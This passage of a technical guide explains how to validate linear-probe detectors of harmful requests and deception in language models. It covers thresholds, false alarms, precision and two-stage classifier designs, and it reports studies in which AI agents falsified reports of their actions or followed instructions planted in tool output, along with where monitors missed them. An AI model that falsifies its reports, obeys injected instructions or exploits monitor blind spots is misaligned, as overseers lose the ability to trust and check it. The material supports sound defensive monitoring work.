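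Probing worked best when $\lambda$ was about equal to the average variance per coordinate, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The plain mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89. The best directions for steering were much closer to the mean difference, with $\lambda$ at 10 to 316 times the average variance. The best $\lambda$ for probing differed from the best $\lambda$ for steering in all six combinations of model and concept, and in 59 of 60 cases when Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers.

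In the earlier whitening example, the whitened probe had weights of 0.25 for topic and 4 for requested action, so its score depended mostly on requested action. But the mean difference between harmless and harmful requests was 4 in topic and only 1 in requested action. The cosine between the two directions is 0.30, so a push along the probe's direction moves a request only 30% as far along the mean difference as an equally long push along the mean difference itself.

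The best probe steered truthfulness only 21 to 64% as strongly as the mean difference did, but it steered sentiment about equally well. Intermediate directions steered sentiment 27 to 56% more strongly than the mean difference, though this gain shrank or disappeared when the texts for probing and steering matched. The finding that the best probing and steering directions differ is therefore firmer than the exact position of the best steering direction.

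Anyone who needs both a detector and a steering vector should fit and test them separately. Weak steering by a well-fitted probe is poor evidence that the probe is a bad detector.

### Does a detector have to be causal?

Some researchers regard a probe as unproven until an intervention confirms it. They are right when the claim is about the model, such as "this direction is how the model decides to refuse", because a probe can be accurate whether the model uses the direction or the direction merely accompanies one it uses. They are also right when the plan is to change the model's behaviour through the direction.

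A detector has to sort texts correctly, so the evidence that matters is its performance on opposites, matched pairs and edits. Causal evidence can't replace this, because interventions test a direction's effect on the model's behaviour, which may not match the concept. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to blow up a balloon may have a direction that fully controls its refusals. Ablating that direction would stop the refusals, but a probe along it would flag the balloon question, which is harmless.

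The best argument for wanting causal evidence anyway is that a probe without it may rely on a cue the model doesn't need, and such a probe can fail when users alter the cue or further training removes it. By contrast, a harmful behaviour may be harder to produce without activity along a direction it depends on. This is plausible, but further training could also make the behaviour depend on a different direction, so a causal probe needs retesting after every model update, like any other probe.

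### Reading the situation instead of the coming action

The distinction matters more for a monitor that is meant to raise an alarm before a model acts. Harmful situations and harmful actions often occur together, so a probe can seem to predict the action when it has only detected the situation. Fomin and colleagues tested this with three kinds of internal signal and got negative results for all three.

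Their first direction separated a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original model with an AUROC of 1.000. When the direction was used as a monitor, its score never crossed the threshold in any of 342 cases where the model then continued an unsafe course of action. If the cases were independent, the true-positive rate is probably below 1%. The direction distinguished two models, which is a different task from distinguishing safe and unsafe moments within one model.

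Fomin and colleagues tested probes in Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of a partly written unsafe response. The probes identified the prompt's subject area with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting what the model would do next had an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. When the researchers trained probes on one subject area and tested them on another, the probes gave no improvement in five of six cases. A probe trained on all the areas together could therefore seem to predict the model's behavior when it is actually detecting the subject area.

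The third test used the emotion directions in Gemma. Fomin and colleagues compared two prompts that began with the same text and found no difference in the activations before the prompts diverged. The activations must match there, because each token's activations depend only on the text up to that point. This limits every monitor of this kind. If a model receives one prompt ten times and acts harmfully in three of the runs, its activations at the end of the prompt are the same in all ten, apart from small numerical differences. A probe at that point can at most estimate that the risk is about 30%, and can't identify which runs will be harmful.

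A fair test needs prompts that describe similar situations but lead to harmful actions at different rates. The tester runs each prompt many times, records how often the model takes a harmful action, and checks whether the probe's score rises with that rate among prompts of the same kind. A filter that screens users' requests doesn't have to pass this test, since it only has to classify the request itself.

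## Setting an alarm threshold and estimating false alarms in use

A probe that passes all these checks still needs a threshold for blocking a request or sending it to a reviewer. AUROC doesn't help much in choosing one, because it doesn't reflect how many false alarms the operator can tolerate or how rare harmful text is.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC equals the true-positive rate averaged over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. A filter on ordinary traffic usually has to work at a false-positive rate below 1%, which is only a hundredth of that range. A probe that detected no true positives at false-positive rates below 1% could still have an AUROC of 0.99.

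Suppose two probes both have an AUROC of 0.95. Probe A scores 5% of harmful texts below every harmless text and the rest above every harmless text, so it can catch 95% of harmful texts without a false alarm. Probe B scores 5% of harmless texts above every harmful text and the rest below, so it can't catch any harmful text without also flagging that 5%. If at most 1% of harmless texts may be flagged, probe B is useless. A real probe can easily behave like probe B when harmless texts are on the same topic as the harmful ones.

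Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a similar gap in monitors for AI agents. One probe predicted whether an agent would follow instructions planted in a tool's output. Its AUROC over single attempts was 0.92, but at a threshold chosen to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed such instructions.

A probe's AUROC can fall while its performance at the alarm threshold improves. When Gao trained a refusal-predicting probe for low false-positive rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the threshold set for a 10% false-positive limit, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao had already seen the test results, and a version trained for a 5% limit did worse than the original, so this example illustrates the mismatch but isn't a reason to recommend the training method.

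### How many alarms are correct

The share of alarms that are correct is called precision. If $\pi$ is the share of harmful texts in the traffic, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Suppose 1% of 100,000 requests are harmful, and a detector flags 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. It then raises 950 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so its precision is 950/1,940, or about 49%.

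Now suppose 5% of the harmless requests are on the same topics as the harmful ones, and the detector flags 80% of that 5%.

| Requests | Number | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 95% | 950 |
| Harmless, same topic | 4,950 | 80% | 3,960 |
| Other harmless | 94,050 | 1% | about 941 |

Precision falls to 950/5,851, or about 16%. A builder who had tested only on unrelated harmless text would have measured the 1% false-alarm rate and expected 49% precision.

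The traffic shares are assumptions. The 80% is within the range that Schwarz measured with mean-difference probes on matched requests. If 0.1% of requests were harmful and everything else stayed the same, precision would be under 2%.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) measured how prevalence affected the precision of a program that scanned share-index futures prices for sudden moves that might mark an economic announcement. Official calendars later showed which detections were real. Precision averaged 0.955 on two sets of dates where announcements were certain or likely. On a third set, where only about 10% of the dates had an announcement, it was 0.183, compared with the 0.177 predicted by the formula.

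The program's false-positive rate was about 36%, but the first two sets didn't show this because they contained few or no dates without an announcement. A harm detector's high false-positive rate can likewise go unnoticed if the detector is tested mostly on harmful examples.

### Fixing the threshold on harmless traffic

To limit false alarms, the threshold should be set using harmless texts, which Schwarz's fifth-percentile rule does not do. The sample has to include harmless texts on the same topic as the harmful ones. In the example above, these make up 5% of texts, so flagging 20% of them would be enough to reach a 1% limit on false alarms (5% · 20% = 1%).

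How many harmless texts are enough depends on the limit. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among $m$ harmless texts, and the detector raises an alarm only above it. If more than a share $\alpha$ of all harmless texts scored above this threshold, then all $m$ sampled texts must have come from the remaining share. The chance of this is at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. For 95% confidence, the chance must be at most 0.05, so

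$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

| False-positive limit | Harmless texts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are minimum numbers, and a threshold at the highest harmless score may miss most harmful texts. A larger sample permits a lower threshold. With 1,000 harmless texts and a 1% limit, the threshold can be the fifth-highest score. Four texts (0.4%) then score above it, which leaves a margin below the limit for sampling error.

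The texts must be independent, so ten messages from one conversation don't count as ten texts. In one of Gao's four tests, the data contained thousands of scored steps but only 23 independent harmless task templates for setting the threshold. That was too few even for a 10% limit, so the monitor raised no alarms, and its false-positive rate of zero doesn't show that it worked.

The operator also has to decide whether to measure the false alarm rate per message or per conversation. If a detector flags 5% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it raises at least one false alarm in 40% of harmless ten-message conversations, since $1 - 0.95^{10} = 0.40$. With 20 messages, the figure is 64%. Errors within a conversation are usually correlated, which lowers these figures, but the operator has to measure by how much.

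A reasonable procedure is:

1. Choose the unit that a reviewer or user would count, such as a conversation, and score each one by its highest-scoring message if any message can trigger the alarm.
2. Draw a random sample of recent traffic, have people remove the harmful texts, and collect a separate sample of same-topic harmless text. A random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 50 same-topic texts if they made up 5% of traffic.
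3. Set one false-positive limit for ordinary traffic and another for same-topic text. Find the threshold that each limit requires and use the higher one.
4. Measure how much harmful text the detector still catches. If it catches too little, the operator needs a better probe or a second classifier, because no threshold will meet both requirements.
5. Test the fixed threshold on new traffic, preferably from a later period.

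The last step matters because the confidence calculation assumes that future traffic resembles the sample. In Gao's test with planted instructions, thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% produced them in 18.7 to 20.0% of new cases. If the old and new cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate as high as 18.7% for that probe would have been about 0.2%.

Once the detector is running, reviewers can estimate its precision by reading a random sample of its alarms. If the true precision is 16%, reading 200 alarms gives an estimate accurate to within about 5 percentage points. Estimating how many harmful requests it misses takes much more reading. In the example, the detector misses 50 harmful requests among the roughly 94,000 it doesn't flag, so a random sample of 1,000 unflagged requests would contain about 0.5 harmful ones on average.

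### Deception probes at low false-positive rates

Deception probes have to tell a deceptive answer from its opposite, an honest answer about the same kind of task. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps under various pressures, such as a conflicting order from a superior or a corrupted file. A language model compared the agents' reports with logs of what they had done. The team then replayed the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a linear probe on its activations to detect falsification, meaning an explicit claim that the log contradicts.

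The probe had an AUROC of 0.979 on runs by Gemini models, 37 with falsification and 295 without. Its detection rate depended heavily on the threshold.

| False-positive rate, per neutral turn | Falsified runs detected | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) | 9–34% |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) | 41–71% |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) | 91–100% |

If the scores had followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.979 would correspond to about 71% detection at a 1% false-positive rate. The measured detection rate was 18.9%, so estimating detection from AUROC can't replace measuring it at the intended threshold.

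The two rates in the table are also in different units. Zhang and colleagues counted false positives per turn but detections per run, and the benchmark's runs averaged 16 turns. If errors were independent across turns, a 2% false positive rate per turn would mean a false alarm in 28% of honest runs.

The AUROC suggests a lower figure. It is the true-positive rate averaged over all false-positive rates, so the average miss rate is 1 − 0.979 = 0.021. At the 2% threshold and every stricter one, the probe misses at least 43% of falsified runs. If the threshold flags a share $F$ of honest runs, then $0.43F$ can't exceed 0.021, so $F$ is at most about 5%. This assumes that the AUROC was calculated from the same whole-run scores. Even with this limit, the false-positive rate per run could be more than twice the rate in the table.

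A deception probe that works in one situation may fail in another. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 9B using the same factual statements, preceded once by an instruction to be honest and once by an instruction to deceive. They varied the instructions to target different types of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten datasets.

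| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 | |
| One general probe, chosen on separate validation examples | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset, chosen on that dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The gain of 0.108 is an upper bound on what choosing among these type-specific probes could achieve on those datasets, because the researchers picked the best probes after seeing all the test results. Most people who had to choose in advance would gain less. Part of the gain is also luck, as it is when a builder picks the best of many layers.

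Some of it seems to be real, however. The probe that Natarajan and colleagues found to be the best of 16 on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On synthetic data with a known type of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types but was among the top three for only 8.

Probes can score higher than 0.797. Those trained on part of a test dataset reached at least 0.993 on the rest of it in nine of the ten cases, though they may have learned quirks of the dataset. A builder who knows which kind of deception matters should therefore collect examples of it for both training and validation. The standard probe's average AUROC of 0.689 obscured a score of 0.374 on one dataset, where the probe tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

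### Probes as a first stage

More false alarms are acceptable if an alarm only sends the text to a stronger classifier. In the example with same-topic text, the probe flags 5,851 of 100,000 requests. Suppose a second classifier reads only those, confirms 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones. About 903 correct alarms and 98 false ones remain, so precision rises from 16% to 90%, while overall detection falls from 95% to 90%. The 2% rate has to be measured on texts the probe has flagged, because many of them will be same-topic text, on which the second classifier is also likely to do worse than on ordinary traffic.

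Anthropic uses this design to guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a linear probe that monitors every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a fine-tuned language model. The final score combines both outputs. They ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month as a shadow deployment, recording its decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

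Since the 0.05% includes correct alarms, the false-positive rate can't be noticeably higher than that. The precision is unknown because the paper doesn't report how many flagged exchanges were harmful. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, but the paper gives no figure for this either. This is an example of the same-topic problem, which the second stage has to correct.

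*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the system increased refusals by 0.38% on a sample of 5,000 conversations. Its developers chose thresholds under separate false-positive limits for different kinds of text, including 0.5% on ordinary multi-turn chats and 5% on OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusals. A two-stage system without a probe flagged only 0.036% of traffic, so the improvement from 0.38% to 0.05% doesn't come from the probe alone. Adding the probe mainly reduced computation, by a factor of about eight.

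Google DeepMind's detector screens for requests that would help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their findings informed probes now running in Gemini. They averaged the error rates with weights of 50 for false positives on ordinary text, 5 for missed harmful requests and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions. They accepted more errors on security questions because harmful requests are rare and they wanted almost no false alarms on ordinary text.

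According to the paper's list of datasets, however, the validation data used to set thresholds contained no security questions, so the weight of 2 affected only the final comparison. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of short harmless security questions and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The percentages for the multi-turn set are all consistent with a total of 61 conversations. If that is the total, 11.5% is 7 of 61, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 22%.

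The probe caught 91.4% of short harmful requests. About 48% of its alarms would be correct, given its false-positive rates for short prompts and the traffic shares assumed in the example.

Kramár and colleagues also tested a two-stage system that accepts the probe's decision when the score is below a lower threshold or above an upper one, and sends the prompts in between to a language model. The system used Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts and had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Gemini alone. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so the evidence that the system costs less is stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate. Requests that score above the upper threshold get no second check, which is risky if harmless text on the same topic can score that high.

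### When the traffic changes

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on very long ones, which included a lot of computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Harmful short requests missed | Harmful long requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
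| Probe using the highest token scores | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The linear probe almost never detected a harmful request in a long prompt, because a short request barely changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The second probe has 20 sets of weights and sums the highest token score from each. It caught every harmful request but flagged most harmless long prompts, probably because a longer text has more chances to contain a high-scoring token. Both probes looked usable on short prompts. The selected probe, which is not linear, takes the highest weighted average over windows of ten tokens and avoids both failures.

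The same selected probe missed 26% of conversations that became harmful over several turns, about three times its miss rate on short requests. An operator should therefore measure error rates again when users start sending longer texts, the product gains a new kind of user, or the model changes. Monitoring the overall alarm rate can reveal a sudden change, but a fall in harmful requests could hide a rise in false alarms.

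### What a validation report should contain

The report should give counts and confidence intervals for every rate. A probe with no false alarms in 100 harmless texts could still have a true false-alarm rate of 3%, and 2 false alarms in 200 texts give an interval from 0.3% to 3.6%. Texts derived from the same original should count as one group when calculating the intervals.

| Item | What to report |
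|---|---|
| Definition | What counts as the concept, including how the labels treat quotations, warnings and reports by bystanders |
| Set-up | Model version, layer, prompt format, rule for combining tokens, and threshold |
| Unit and timing | Whether rates are per message, conversation or task, and how much text the detector has read when it decides |
| Data | Sources, dates, languages, text lengths, who labelled the texts and how often they agreed |
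| Separation | How the training, threshold and test sets differ, with no shared pairs, templates or users |
| Detection | True-positive rate at the deployed threshold for each type of harm |
| False alarms | Separate false-positive rates for the opposite pole, negated counterparts, same-topic harmless text and the absence class, plus a random sample of ordinary traffic |
| Ranking | AUROC against each of these classes, and pair ranking where there are matched pairs |
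| Comparison | Results for a word-count classifier and a strong text classifier on the same examples |
| Expected precision | The share of correct alarms for several plausible shares of harmful and same-topic text, with the assumptions stated |
| Changed conditions | Results on longer texts, multi-turn conversations, other languages and later traffic |
| Consequences | What happens after an alarm, how many alarms reviewers can handle, and what a false alarm costs the user |
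| Retesting | Which changes to the model, prompt or traffic require new measurements |
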